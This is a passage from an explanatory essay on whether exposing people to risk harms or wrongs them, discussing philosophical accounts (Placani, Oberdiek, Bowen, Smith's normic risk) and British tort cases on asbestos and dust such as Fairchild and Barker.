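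According to Placani, Perry's *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) distinguishes core interests from the interests that derive from them. Robinson has a core interest in not drowning. He also has an interest in nobody putting him in danger of drowning, but only because he has that core interest. Perry thinks that only a setback to a core interest is a harm, so a person who endangers Robinson without injuring him has not harmed him.

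Placani objects that Perry assumes that being exposed to a risk sets back no core interest, so his conclusion follows too easily. The objection seems fair, but ordinary cases give Perry some independent support. A woman wants her bus to be on time because she wants to see a play. The bus is on time, but the theatre cancels the play. It would be odd to say that the punctual bus made her evening a little better. If Robinson wanted to be out of danger only so that he wouldn't drown, he got what he really wanted because the winter was dry.

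In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) defends the desire-based view, on which people can suffer harm when others expose them to unwanted risks. Zhou concedes that the view is widely unpopular and regards the claim that no such harm exists as arguably the strongest challenge to it. The view relies on an account of harm explained in Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), on which people suffer harm if their wellbeing is lower than it was before. On a desire-based account of wellbeing, an unwanted risk lowers it, so Robinson is worse off in January than he was in August. Perry also compares people's situations with their earlier ones, so he and Zhou disagree mainly about whether a wish to be safe should count in assessing harm.

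Being exposed to a risk might itself be a harm for some people. A man might hate being in danger for its own sake, even if he were guaranteed to come to no harm. That attitude seems unusual, and perhaps confused. If exposure harms only people like him, most victims of pure risks have suffered no harm. Nor has a newborn baby on the island, who has no wishes about risk, or a thrill-seeker who moved there for the danger. People who hold desire-based accounts of wellbeing may accept this, since they think that what is good for people depends on what they want. But it would be strange if the shovellers had harmed Robinson and not the baby in the next room.

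Finkelstein's way of measuring risk has a different problem. Robinson belongs both to the group of people who live on islands in lakes full of waste and to the group who keep a rowing boat by the door. Suppose that one in ten of the first group drown in a typical winter and one in a hundred of the second. If he would object to a one-in-ten risk but tolerate one in a hundred, then whether anyone has harmed him depends on which group we put him in. Stefánsson's ideal reasoner avoids this problem by taking account of everything that matters, including the waste and the rowing boat.

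### Fewer safe options

John Oberdiek bases his defence of the thesis on autonomy, which Perry himself counts as a core interest. He follows Joseph Raz, who holds that people need an adequate range of acceptable options to shape their own lives. Setting a trap on a path makes it unsafe to walk there, and Oberdiek thinks this takes a safe option away even from a walker who goes another way and never hears about the trap. In another of his examples, someone shoots at you without your noticing and the bullet passes just beside your head. One step to the left would have killed you, so in his view you had less freedom to move safely. He calls this harm "non-material" because it affects a person's options rather than their body or feelings.

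This describes Robinson's winter rather well. He could have stayed at home or gone to the mainland, but staying at home was no longer safe.

Rowe directs the argument against subjective risk at this view, because Oberdiek assesses risks by the evidence a reasonable person would have. Suppose that Adam is sitting on a bench and Beth points a six-chambered revolver at him, meaning to kill him. She has loaded one cartridge and reasonably believes that it is live, but it is a blank. On her evidence, there is a one-in-six chance that pulling the trigger will kill him, but in fact there is no chance. Rowe says that this risk exists only in Beth's mind and that her belief cannot set back Adam's interests. Her mistake doesn't make the bench unsafe in the way that a trap can make a path unsafe. If Adam looked up and saw the gun, he would be afraid, but that fear would be a separate harm.

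Rowe's description is a little unfair to Oberdiek, who relies on what the evidence supports, not on what Beth believes. But Oberdiek's view is still unconvincing. In the version of the lake story with a forgotten drain, Robinson was at risk on the best evidence but safe at home, and it is hard to name an option he had lost. The view is much more convincing if the waste really could have flooded the island, but it then relies on objective risk, and Oberdiek has to answer Rowe's other argument.

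A Jotwell review of Oberdiek's work questions whether pure risks limit options in more than a metaphorical sense. In some cases, the victim has as many choices as before. Robinson, for example, was able to spend the winter at home, and he did. Oberdiek can reply that this choice turned out well only by luck, but that seems to be another way of saying that Robinson was at risk.

Placani objects that the view misses what is serious about many risks. A survivor of an attempted murder would complain that someone tried to kill her, and would hardly mention that she could no longer step safely to the left. Placani also imagines someone firing at a patient in a coma. The patient can't move, so the shot removes none of her options, but it puts her in as much danger as it would anyone else.

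Oberdiek's view also gives too little weight to the size of a risk. A trap that works half the time is far more dangerous than one that works once in 200 times, but both make it possible that a walker will be harmed, and Oberdiek treats that possibility as what matters. The neighbour who makes toast would then restrict the options of everyone on the street, however small the risk of fire. It would be sensible to say instead that an option stops being acceptable only when its risk passes some threshold, but someone would have to choose the threshold, and that choice would determine whether small risks harm anyone.

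### Being treated as a target

Placani wants to explain what these victims would complain about. Her main claim covers only risks that people impose on purpose, without the victim's consent and with the further aim of causing harm. In one example, a woman takes aim at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a car gets in the way and stops her. Placani thinks the mother is worse off than before because her daughter, by making her a target, has denied her equal worth as a human being. On Placani's view, this sets back the mother's interest in dignity, which is a welfare interest because people need others to recognise their standing before they can expect fair treatment of any kind.

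She sets aside people who mean to create a danger but don't want anyone to get hurt, such as the organiser of a drag race who puts obstacles on the course to make it more exciting. She says reckless and careless people may also damage others' dignity, but she doesn't try to work out when. The fifty-one shovellers want to get rid of their waste and have nothing against Robinson, so her main claim doesn't apply to them.

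Rowe objects that this explanation doesn't depend on the risk. When Beth pulls the trigger on her blank, she treats Adam's life as hers to take, just as she would with a live round. If that harms him, then an act with no objective chance of injuring anyone can cause the same harm. Placani requires the risk to be real, but it isn't obvious why she should, since the insult to Adam lies in what Beth is trying to do.

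The objection is easier to see when the danger has a natural cause. A rotten tree hanging over a path may be as likely to kill a walker as a badly aimed shot, but it involves no insult. If exposure to the danger from the tree does not harm the walker, then exposure to the danger from the shot does not seem to harm her either. Perhaps the shooter insulted her, but one could also say that the shooter wronged her without harming her, by violating a right not to be put in danger.

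### A danger that everyone shares

All three defences are harder to apply when a risk falls on everybody and few people notice it. Suppose a thousand factories release a new gas. The gas from any six hundred of them is enough to create a one-in-a-million chance that, within ten years, a reaction in the upper atmosphere will kill everyone on Earth. Gas from the remaining four hundred doesn't raise that chance. Only a few thousand people have heard of the gas, and after ten years nothing has happened. Each factory's release is a NESS condition of the risk, though its marginal risk is zero.

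The few thousand people who know about the gas may have lost sleep worrying about it. That is a harm, but it is small and unevenly spread, and a factory that no journalist wrote about may have contributed nothing to their worry.

On the preference view, whether the factories have harmed people depends mostly on how specific a preference has to be. Hardly anyone has a preference about this gas in particular, but nearly everyone would rather not be in danger. If that general wish is enough, the factories have harmed most of the eight billion people alive. But each of those people also frustrates the same wish in somebody else by driving to work or lighting a stove. Everyone would then be harming people all day long, and it would be difficult to treat "harm" as a serious accusation.

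If being exposed to a risk is a harm, the harm lies in the joint risk. People want to be out of danger, and they would have been in the same danger with 999 factories. Comparing their situation with the past doesn't single out one factory's harm either. They were worse off once six hundred factories had opened than they were at the start, but the opening of the thousandth made them no worse off than the day before. A sufficient-set account can apply here, because the exposure has occurred and each factory contributed to it.

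The result is different if each factory independently adds a small chance of its own, as each blasting team did on the hill. If each adds about one in a billion, then each has exposed everyone to a separate risk that they would prefer to avoid. There are then a thousand harms, though few people would make even a small effort to avoid any one of them.

Oberdiek's comparison with traps does not carry over well to the gas. A trap makes one path unsafe and leaves the others open, whereas the gas is everywhere and makes every path worse by the same tiny amount. A one-in-a-million risk is surely not enough to make an option unacceptable. Ordinary life is more dangerous than that, so if it were enough, nobody would have any acceptable options, and nobody would have had any before the factories opened. The factories have therefore taken no options away. If the risk were one in ten, people could reasonably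 be said to have lost something important, perhaps the ability to plan for old age with any confidence. But the combined risk would have caused that loss, and one would again need a sufficient-set account to connect it with a single factory.

Any harm to people's dignity, by contrast, would depend on each owner's attitude. Suppose one owner hopes the gas will kill everyone, while another commissioned careful studies and sincerely believes it is harmless. Only the first has shown contempt for the world's eight billion people, although both factories release the same amount of gas. A single owner can inflict this harm without a sufficient set, but whether an owner inflicts it is a poor guide to whether they contributed to the danger. There may also be no harm to dignity in this case at all. Placani's definition of risking requires making the eventual harm more likely, and even the malicious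 owner hasn't done that if the other 999 factories were enough on their own.

Only the preference view, then, implies that nearly everybody suffers a harm that all the factories helped to produce, and it implies this only if a general wish for safety counts.

### Counting the exposure and the death

If exposure to a risk is a harm and the harm risked then happens as well, has the victim suffered two harms or one? Suppose that two islanders drown. One faced a one-in-ten chance of drowning, the other faced a one-in-two chance, and neither knew about the risk. If exposure is a harm, and a greater risk is a greater harm, then adding up the harms implies that the second islander suffered more, which few people would say. Placani considers a more extreme case, in which a broken leg might come at the end of an infinite series of growing risks of a broken leg, and the victim would have suffered every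 one of them as well as the break.

Finkelstein answers that the final harm *absorbs* the risks that led to it, and Placani adopts this view. Placani calls a harmful risk a "seed-harm", since we don't count a seed in addition to the plant that grew from it. We therefore count Robinson's exposure to the risk only if he lives, because his drowning would absorb it.

Absorption has the odd implication that drowning adds less harm the more likely it was. Suppose that drowning is a harm of 100 units, and that exposure to the risk is a harm of 100 units multiplied by the probability of drowning. The first islander's exposure is then a harm of 10 units and the second's is a harm of 50. If both drown, absorption gives each a total of 100, as it should. But it also implies that drowning made the first islander worse off by 90 units and the second by only 50, although each lost a life of the same length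 and quality. It is also unclear why the earlier harm should disappear, since a man's death in April doesn't absorb the theft of his savings in March.

Defenders of the autonomy and dignity views may not need absorption. A man who can't safely live in his own house for three months, and then drowns, has lost two different things. So has a woman whose attacker treats her life as worthless and then kills her. Adding these losses together doesn't count anything twice. It implies that the islander who was in greater danger fared worse overall, at least if greater danger means a greater loss of safe options, but a defender could accept that.

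The preference view faces a more serious problem. If Robinson drowns, the obvious reason not to count his exposure to the risk as a further harm is that he minded the danger only because he might drown. But this is an equally good reason not to count the exposure as a harm when he survives.

Absorption also fails to prevent double counting in advance. Let *p* be the probability of the harm risked and *H* its size, and suppose again that exposure is a harm of *pH*. The expected harm from drowning alone is *pH*. With absorption, the victim suffers *H* if the harm occurs and *pH* if it doesn't, so the expected total is:

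*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *pH* = *pH*(2 − *p*)

For Robinson, this comes to 19 units instead of 10. The smaller the risk, the closer the total gets to double. In the case of the gas, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. An official who also counted exposure as a harm would put the total at almost 16,000. After the ten years passed safely, she would have to report that the factories had done as much harm as 8,000 deaths, even though they had shortened no one's life.

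A defender could avoid this by saying that exposure to the risk is much less bad than the harm multiplied by its probability. The official's figure would then hardly change, but each factory would have contributed to only a slight harm.

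## How imposing a risk can be wrong without being a harm

The gunman who played Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger seems to have done something seriously wrong, whether or not exposure to a risk is a harm. Suppose his revolver had six chambers and she never found out. Smith observes that no amount of pleasure could justify what he did, and that the state could legitimately punish him, perhaps severely.

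Most people would say it was wrong because he could have killed her, but he didn't kill her, and it isn't obvious how the wrongness of something he never did can explain why his act was wrong. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. "Isolationists" look for something bad about the risk itself, such as a harm, a loss of safe options or a kind of domination over the victim. "Unificationists" think that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong. Unificationists can easily explain why it is worse to risk a person's life than to risk her finger at the same odds. Maheshwari thinks both kinds of explanation can be true.

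### Passing the buck

In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) raise two objections to explaining wrongful risks by harm or lost autonomy. One, the Separation Objection, starts from the claim that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. This is plausible whatever makes the act wrong. Suppose it is wrong to burn down an ancient forest that nobody will ever visit. It then seems wrong to let off fireworks beside the forest, even though this endangers nobody and removes nobody's options. If harm explains why it is wrong to endanger people, we need a different explanation for the forest, and it is a coincidence that risking the wrong act is wrong in both cases.

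Their Determinism Objection is that neither explanation works in a deterministic world, where Rowe's perfect predictor could have known that the sleeper would live. Yet the gunman's conduct would seem no less wrong if physicists proved that the world is deterministic.

Parr and Slavny instead propose the *Buck-Passing Account*, which Maheshwari quotes and discusses. On this account, risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of whatever facts would make the act itself wrong. If killing the sleeper would be wrong because it would violate her rights, pulling the trigger is wrong because it makes that violation more likely. If it would be wrong because she wants to live, pulling the trigger is wrong because it makes the gunman more likely to frustrate that wish. To survive the Determinism Objection, the account presumably needs evidence-relative probabilities, or another kind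 that can lie between zero and one in a deterministic world.

Maheshwari has two objections. One is that some of the facts that make an act wrong don't become more probable when somebody takes a risk. Suppose the gunman hopes to kill the sleeper, and this intention is part of what would make killing her wrong. It also seems to be part of what makes pulling the trigger wrong. But he already has the intention, so pulling the trigger doesn't make it more likely that he has it.

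Maheshwari also objects that the account may be circular. To risk killing somebody is just to raise the probability of killing her, so we seem to learn only that risking is wrong because it is risking. This objection seems less serious, because Parr and Slavny say which probabilities matter, and their answer explains why it is wrong to risk killing the sleeper but not to risk making her sneeze.

On Maheshwari's own *Simple Account*, when it is wrong to risk doing something, the risk is wrong because doing that thing is wrong in general. Judith Jarvis Thomson had pointed out an obstacle to such explanations. If a gunman risks killing someone but the gun doesn't fire, he hasn't harmed anyone, so we can't say he acted wrongly because he did. Maheshwari replies that killing is wrong in general, whether or not this man kills anyone. She compares him with someone who tries to kill and fails, whose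 attempt is wrong because killing is wrong. The explanation also works if the gun is fake and the gunman doesn't know it.

Parr and Slavny's explanation depends on how probable certain facts become, whereas Maheshwari's starts from a general truth that is not a matter of probability. This allows her to include intentions, but it doesn't explain why the size of a risk matters, because killing is equally wrong whether the danger comes from a revolver or a toaster. She recognises that size does matter, since we may give food to a starving man despite a slight chance that it will poison him, but not if it probably will. Still, the Simple Account explains only why wrongful risks are wrong, and we need something else to determine which risks are wrongful.

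### What Tom risks

To apply either account to Tom, we have to decide which act he risks. If the act is making the difference to whether Robinson drowns, Tom risks nothing, because the other fifty loads are enough for a storm to flood the island. If the act is helping to drown Robinson, Tom raises its probability from zero to one in ten by tipping in his load.

On the second description, the Buck-Passing Account and the Simple Account both explain why Tom's act is wrong, assuming it would be wrong to help drown Robinson when fifty others are enough to do it. Neither account supports that assumption. Barry and Øverland's critics question the same assumption when they ask why joining a set of killers is wrong if it changes nothing.

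We could instead say that the fifty-one shovellers together risk drowning Robinson. Both accounts can explain why this is wrong, because drowning him would be wrong. But to conclude anything about Tom, we also need the premise that each person who takes part in wrongfully imposing a risk acts wrongly.

### A right not to be put at risk

If people have a right not to be put at risk, the gunman violated the sleeper's right even if he did her no harm. The main puzzle is that almost everything people do carries some risk to somebody. According to Stockholm University's description of a research project on the subject, Robert Nozick first discussed this puzzle in 1974. Nozick treated rights as absolute, and he took a right against a risk to be as strong as the right against the harm itself. Together, these assumptions would forbid driving, cooking and most other ordinary activities.

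David McCarthy responds to this problem by saying that we constantly infringe each other's rights but often have good enough reasons. On this view, the man who makes toast, with perhaps a one-in-billions chance of killing his neighbour, infringes the neighbour's right. But if wanting toast is a good enough reason to infringe it, the right can't be worth much.

Another possible solution is that we have a right only against risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000. But suppose a man puts one bullet in one of a hundred thousand six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random and plays Russian roulette on the sleeper. The chance that he kills her is one in 600,000, yet he still seems to violate her rights.

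A threshold also makes it too easy to avoid violating anybody's rights by spreading a risk. In an example Smith discusses, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the risks are independent, dumping it in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody. But if the threshold is one in 500,000, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights.

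The same thing happens when many people each impose a small part of the risk. Suppose ten thousand people each independently expose Robinson to a one-in-a-million risk of death. His total risk is about 1 per cent, but none of them crosses the threshold. A right against every risk, however small, would cover all ten thousand. But if that right protects Robinson only from increases in his risk, it still wouldn't cover Tom, because Tom's load doesn't increase Robinson's risk.

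### How strong the right is

In a 2021 article in *Law and Philosophy*, Bowen argues that exposure to a risk is not a harm, and points out a problem this creates for rights. On many theories, a right's strength depends on how badly its holder would fare if somebody violated it. The right not to be tortured is stronger than the right not to be slapped because torture is worse. But if the gunman does the sleeper no harm, her right against him seems to have no strength.

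We could measure the strength of a right against being put at risk by the harm that the evidence would lead us to expect. Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, objects that people's rights would then change whenever new evidence became available to others. He looks instead at what could easily have happened, and uses an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which one ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither ball falls, but only the one in the hole is safe, because the other could easily have fallen.

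Bowen's *Safety Condition* applies this idea to rights. The sleeper has a right that the gunman not pull the trigger only if pulling it would leave her worse off in some situation that could easily have come about, and the loss would be serious enough to give him a duty not to pull it. The condition is met because the cylinder could easily have stopped one place further round, which would have killed her. Her right gets its strength from that possible death, even though it didn't happen, and seems equally strong however many chambers there are, as long as she could still easily have died.

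Bowen also discusses people who would have suffered the harm anyway. In one example, an admirer always follows a hitman and will shoot the victim dead at the same moment if the hitman doesn't. To explain why the victim has a right against the hitman, Bowen compares what happens with a nearby possibility in which neither man shoots. He makes a similar point about polluting factories, which tend to cluster along rivers, so that if one had not done the damage, another would have.

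This approach might cover Tom. A storm could easily come and drown Robinson, who would survive the same storm if Tom and eleven others had stayed at home. But it is harder to say whether eleven other people could *easily* have stayed at home than whether one admirer could easily have held his fire. In the case of the thousand factories releasing gas, nobody would be safer unless one factory and four hundred others stayed shut. If that possibility is too remote, people have no right against any single factory, although they would have had one if only a few factories had been superfluous.

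The comparison might also include the man whistling on the shore, since Robinson would be better off if the man had kept quiet and the shovellers had stayed at home. Bowen's condition excludes him because it requires a person's act to *cause* the loss, and his whistling doesn't cause the flooding. But Tom's load then meets the condition only if a superfluous load can be a cause, so we still need a sufficient-set account, or something like it, to show that Robinson has a right against Tom. Even then, meeting the condition wouldn't establish the right, because Bowen treats it as necessary but not sufficient.

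### Risks that need no explanation

Smith solves the toast puzzle by recognising a second kind of risk. If the man with a hundred thousand revolvers kills the sleeper, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be somewhere and was as likely to be in that chamber as in any other. But if a man makes toast and his neighbour dies in a fire, we want to know what went wrong. The explanation might be that the wiring was faulty, or that he had gone out and left the toaster on. Smith calls the risk in the revolver case a high *normic* risk, meaning that the harm would be a fairly normal result of the act.

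To measure this, Smith ranks possible situations by how abnormal they are, with zero for the most normal. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal situations in which the act leads to the harm, minus the rank of the most normal situations in which somebody performs the act. For roulette it is zero, however many revolvers there are. For toast it might be seven. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts that make harm to them too normal a result. He doesn't want to abandon probability, since it explains why using a hundred thousand revolvers is still better than using one.

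Smith argues that the person's intentions don't explain the difference between roulette and toast. He imagines a man whose toaster is broken, and who plays roulette with the hundred thousand revolvers because a stranger offers him a slice of toast for doing so. The man only wants toast, but his act is hardly better than if he wanted to endanger someone. Another man has no wish for toast and switches on his toaster in the hope of slightly endangering his neighbour. He is malicious, but it would be wrong to break his fingers to stop him.

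Normic risk also changes the choice between the pond and the river. If people regularly drink from both, harm would be a normal result either way, and dumping the chemical in the river violates a million people's rights instead of one person's. If a high fence keeps people away from the river, harm there would need explaining, and the river may be the better choice. Smith accepts this even if so many people live downstream that there is still a 63 per cent chance that somebody will climb the fence and be harmed. It is difficult to agree that probability matters so little in this case.

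Normic risk is even less suited to measuring what many people do together, because it doesn't add up the way probability does. Suppose a landslide caused by one mining team's blasting would have an abnormality of three. If ten identical teams worked independently, the abnormality of a landslide would still be three, because the most normal way for the hill to fall would still be for one team's blasting to bring it down. Measured by normic risk alone, the last nine teams would add nothing to the danger, even though they would raise the probability of a landslide from 1 per cent to 9.56 per cent.

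Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have criticised normic accounts, arguing that risks add up. Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that reinterpreting maximal normic risk avoids their criticisms "to an extent". Whether risks add up also matters for decisions. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith defends a theory that uses normalcy instead of a probability cut-off to decide which possibilities people may ignore. If each of a million people may ignore the same abnormal disaster, it can become quite probable without anyone having to consider it.

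Tom's case raises a different problem. Smith admits that it isn't always clear how much the description of an act should include. If we describe Tom as adding a load to a lake that already has fifty, Robinson's drowning in a winter storm would need little explanation, but it would need no more explanation without his load. If we describe him as tipping a load into a lake, it would be extraordinary for that to drown anyone. Tom doesn't make Robinson's drowning more normal under either description.

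### Taking part

So each account needs the premise about taking part, or something close to it, to apply to Tom. Derek Parfit proposed a similar principle for harms, that an act that harms nobody may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In one of his examples, each of a thousand torturers turns a dial by an amount too small for the victim to feel, and together they cause him agony. The corresponding principle for risks would be that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together wrongly endanger someone.

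Shrader-Frechette (1987) criticises Parfit's use of sets of acts, partly because it depends on a questionable notion of collective responsibility, and recommends probabilistic risk assessment instead. Assessing each act's own risk works for the independent blasting, where each team adds almost one percentage point to the risk. Tom, however, adds no risk, and his excuse relies on that fact.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why someone whose act makes no difference should count as a member of the harmful group. The NESS test gives an answer, since it includes Tom and excludes the whistler. But Nefsky also asks why membership should make an act wrong, which the test doesn't explain.

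Christopher Kutz's answer, as she explains it, is that people share responsibility for a joint project when they intend to do their part in it. Suppose two friends are having a picnic, and one fetches the drinks while the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it. The first friend may owe the gardener an apology, because it was their picnic. But he did nothing wrong, so a person can owe a response without having acted wrongly. The shovellers don't even have a joint project, since each just wants to get rid of some waste.

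We can test the premise on a case in which a person's share would clearly be permissible on its own. A hundred people live in a block of flats, and each keeps one can of paraffin in the cellar. The wiring is old, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that it will start a fire in the cellar this winter. The fire would kill the caretaker, who sleeps in the next room, unless there were fewer than sixty cans, in which case it would burn out behind a steel door. It would plainly be wrong for a landlord to store all hundred cans there to save the cost of a shed. Ann, one of the residents, would be free to keep her can there if it were the only one. As things are, her can makes no difference to the caretaker's risk, although it is a NESS condition of that risk.

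If Ann has no reason to suspect that anyone else uses the cellar, it is hard to believe she is acting wrongly, at least given her evidence. We could restrict the premise to people who know, or ought to know, what the others are doing.

But suppose everybody knows, and the building has a rule that allows fifty named residents to keep one can each. Ann is one of them. The fifty residents not named have each stored a can anyway. Ann's can is still a necessary part of many sufficient sets, such as the fifty forbidden cans, her own and nine other permitted ones. The restricted premise therefore implies that she acts wrongly, like the rule-breakers, which seems false. The cellar would have been safe if everybody had kept to the rule as she did, and her neighbours can't make it wrong for her to keep a permitted can by adding forbidden ones. If there were exactly sixty cans, perhaps she ought to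 move hers anyway, but that would be because moving it would make the caretaker safe.

We might then say that it is wrong to take more than a fair share of what people can safely do together. Without the rule, a hundred residents could safely divide fifty-nine cans' worth of paraffin, a little over half a can each. Nefsky discusses Garrett Cullity's similar proposal that people have a collective obligation to prevent harm and that it is unfair of someone not to do her part. She objects that unless Ann's act could play a significant role in preventing the harm, it is unclear why fairness would require it. If the other ninety-nine residents will certainly leave their cans where they are, pouring away half of hers does nothing to protect the caretaker. But if some of them might also cut back, it could help make him safe, so the demand is much easier to justify.

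It is clearer that the caretaker may carry forty-one cans out to the yard without first showing that each owner acted wrongly. If a rule forbids some of the cans, he should take those and leave Ann's. Without a rule, hers may be among the forty-one, and she has a weaker complaint than a neighbour whose bicycle he throws out by mistake.

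## What the law does with contributions to risk

British law almost never lets Robinson sue people just for putting him in danger, even if they wronged him by doing so. But since 1972 British courts have sometimes made people pay for a disease because they contributed to the risk of it, even though nobody could prove that they contributed to the disease itself.

### Dust in the lungs and dust on the skin

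The ordinary rule goes back to *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Wardlaw spent eight years smoothing steel castings in a foundry, and the silica dust in the air gave him pneumoconiosis, a lung disease. Some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and nobody then knew how to stop it from escaping. The rest escaped from grinding machines because the firm had let their extraction pipes clog. Lord Reid held that Wardlaw had to prove that the firm's breach of duty had "caused or materially contributed to" his disease. Any contribution that was more than negligible was enough, and Wardlaw kept his £2,000 in damages.

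The dust from both sources built up in Wardlaw's lungs, much as everyone's waste builds up in Robinson's lake. If the winter storm comes and Robinson drowns, a court could treat Tom's load the same way. In the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Lord Rodger said a claimant can succeed under this rule even if the injury would have occurred without the defendant's act.

The House of Lords went further in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972). The Coal Board sent McGhee to empty hot, dusty brick kilns and provided no showers, so he cycled home caked in sweat and brick dust. Within days he had dermatitis. The Board admitted that the work had caused the dermatitis and that it should have provided showers, but not that showers would have prevented the dermatitis. The doctors could say only that going home unwashed had materially increased the risk.

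Lord Reid thought the disease might have begun in either of two ways. Many small abrasions of the skin may have had to accumulate first, in which case McGhee's position was the same as Wardlaw's. Or the disease may have begun at a single abrasion and spread, in which case the extra abrasions merely gave it more places to start. He leaned towards the first explanation, but nobody could prove it. He allowed the claim anyway, because from a practical point of view he saw "no substantial difference" between materially increasing the risk of an injury and materially contributing to it. Lord Salmon agreed, and left the distinction to "academic discussions between students of philosophy".

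Lord Wilberforce said more candidly that it would be something of a fiction to infer that the lack of showers had contributed to the dermatitis, since the medical expert had declined to infer it. He preferred to say that when nobody can separate the causes of an illness, the person who wrongly created the risk should bear the consequences of that uncertainty.

Two of the mining cases differ in the same way as Lord Reid's two explanations. In one, the teams' tunnels weaken the hill together, like dust accumulating in a lung. In the other, each team's blasting might set off a landslide by itself. If one blast does all the damage, the other teams have contributed only to the risk.

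Mesothelioma, a usually fatal cancer caused by asbestos, seems to work like the blasting. A single fibre may be enough to start it, so more exposure makes the disease more likely but not more severe. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords considered the cases of three men who had breathed in asbestos at several workplaces. One of them, Thomas Fox, spent up to two years insulating pipes, covered in dust from head to foot, and then worked at the Liverpool docks until 1989, where he also handled asbestos. His widow could prove that asbestos had killed him but not whose asbestos it was, so the Court of Appeal rejected her claim.

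The Lords reversed that decision. Each employer that had wrongly and materially increased the risk was liable, even though it might not have caused the disease. Lord Bingham pointed out that otherwise an employer could escape all mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to too much asbestos.

The exception is narrow. In an earlier case, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a doctor had negligently let a baby receive too much oxygen, which was one of five possible causes of the damage to the baby's eyes. The Lords held that raising the risk was not enough to make the health authority liable, and ordered a retrial on causation. They have since explained that the possible causes must all work in the same way, as different employers' asbestos does. This restriction makes the risks easier to compare, but it is hard to defend on principle if contributing to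 a risk is enough for liability, because the doctor in *Wilsher* did that too.

### Dividing the damages in *Barker*

*Fairchild* left open how much each employer had to pay. Three families raised the question in *Barker*, including that of a Mr Patterson, whom four employers had exposed to asbestos. Two of them, responsible for 83.22 per cent of the time he was exposed, were insolvent, as were their insurers. The other two were responsible for about 8.4 per cent each. If the damages for his death were £100,000, joint and several liability would allow his family to collect the full sum from either solvent firm. If each firm owed only its share, the family would get £16,780 in total.

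Four of the five judges held that each defendant should be liable only for a share of the damages, with Lord Rodger dissenting. The judges split three to two on whether the risk was itself the damage.

Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if employers were liable because they had created a risk, consistency suggested that the risk was the damage they had done. A risk, unlike a death, is easy to divide. Someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one, and the two chances are separate. He also thought it fairer for each firm to pay only a share, since these firms were liable only because they *might* have caused the death. A firm that had actually caused it would have no reason to pay less because another firm had caused it too. Lord Scott and Lord Walker agreed.

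Baroness Hale agreed that each employer should pay only a share, but she said the damage was the mesothelioma and its consequences, not the risk of getting it. She reasoned that these employers might have done no harm at all and were paying only because it seemed fair for them to contribute something. She therefore thought it fairest for them to contribute in proportion to the risk they had created.

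Lord Rodger also thought that the disease was the damage, and he concluded that the usual rule of joint and several liability should apply. The families had never claimed compensation for a risk, and even the barrister for Corus, one of the employers, had disowned the argument that the majority adopted. Lord Rodger complained that the majority were creating an "enclave" with its own peculiar rules. Under the ordinary rules, patients whose doctors worsen their prospects can't recover for the increased risk, as the Lords had decided a year earlier in *Gregg v Scott*, and a widow can recover everything from a solvent defendant who was only 5 per cent to blame for an accident. Within the enclave, a widow might receive only 60 per cent from an employer with a 60 per cent chance of having caused her husband's death. In practice, when a firm went bankrupt, its share of the loss fell on the victims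 instead of the other wrongdoers.

Hale's position seems the most stable. Hoffmann accepted that the exception applies only when the worker has developed the disease. If the risk were the damage, it would be odd that the worker suffered it only if he later fell ill. Wright's old proposal to treat exposure as an injury had the same difficulty.

In effect, the judges divided the chance of having caused the illness, rather than the risk as it stood when the men breathed in the dust. Suppose Patterson's total exposure gave him a 1 per cent chance of mesothelioma. A firm responsible for 8.4 per cent of that exposure imposed a risk of 0.084 per cent, but under the majority's rule it pays 8.4 per cent of the damages, which is the chance that its asbestos was the cause *given* that he became ill. That figure is much closer to Barry and Øverland's chance of being part of the cause than to a contribution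 to risk that someone could have measured in advance.

### What Parliament and later judges changed

Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within three months, in section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, said that under the new rule everyone who wrongly exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos dust is jointly and severally liable. A family like the Pattersons can therefore recover everything from a firm responsible for 8.4 per cent of the exposure, and the firm can try to recover some of it from the others. The employer in *Sienkiewicz* had to pay in full, although it had raised the victim's risk by only 18 per cent above the background risk from asbestos in the general atmosphere.

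The Act covers only mesothelioma, so *Barker* still matters for other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man exposed to asbestos by several employers had died of lung cancer. His son argued that each employer had contributed to the cancer itself, as in *Bonnington*. The Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld damages in proportion to each employer's contribution to the risk.

In *Durham v BAI* (2012), most of the Supreme Court judges rejected the idea that the risk itself is the damage. The court had to decide whether insurance policies covering employees' diseases applied to these mesothelioma claims. Arguably they did not if employers were liable only for creating a risk. The majority held that the policies applied. Lord Mance explained that employers were liable for the mesothelioma, not simply for the risk, although the law required only a weak causal link to the disease.

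### Claims for risk alone

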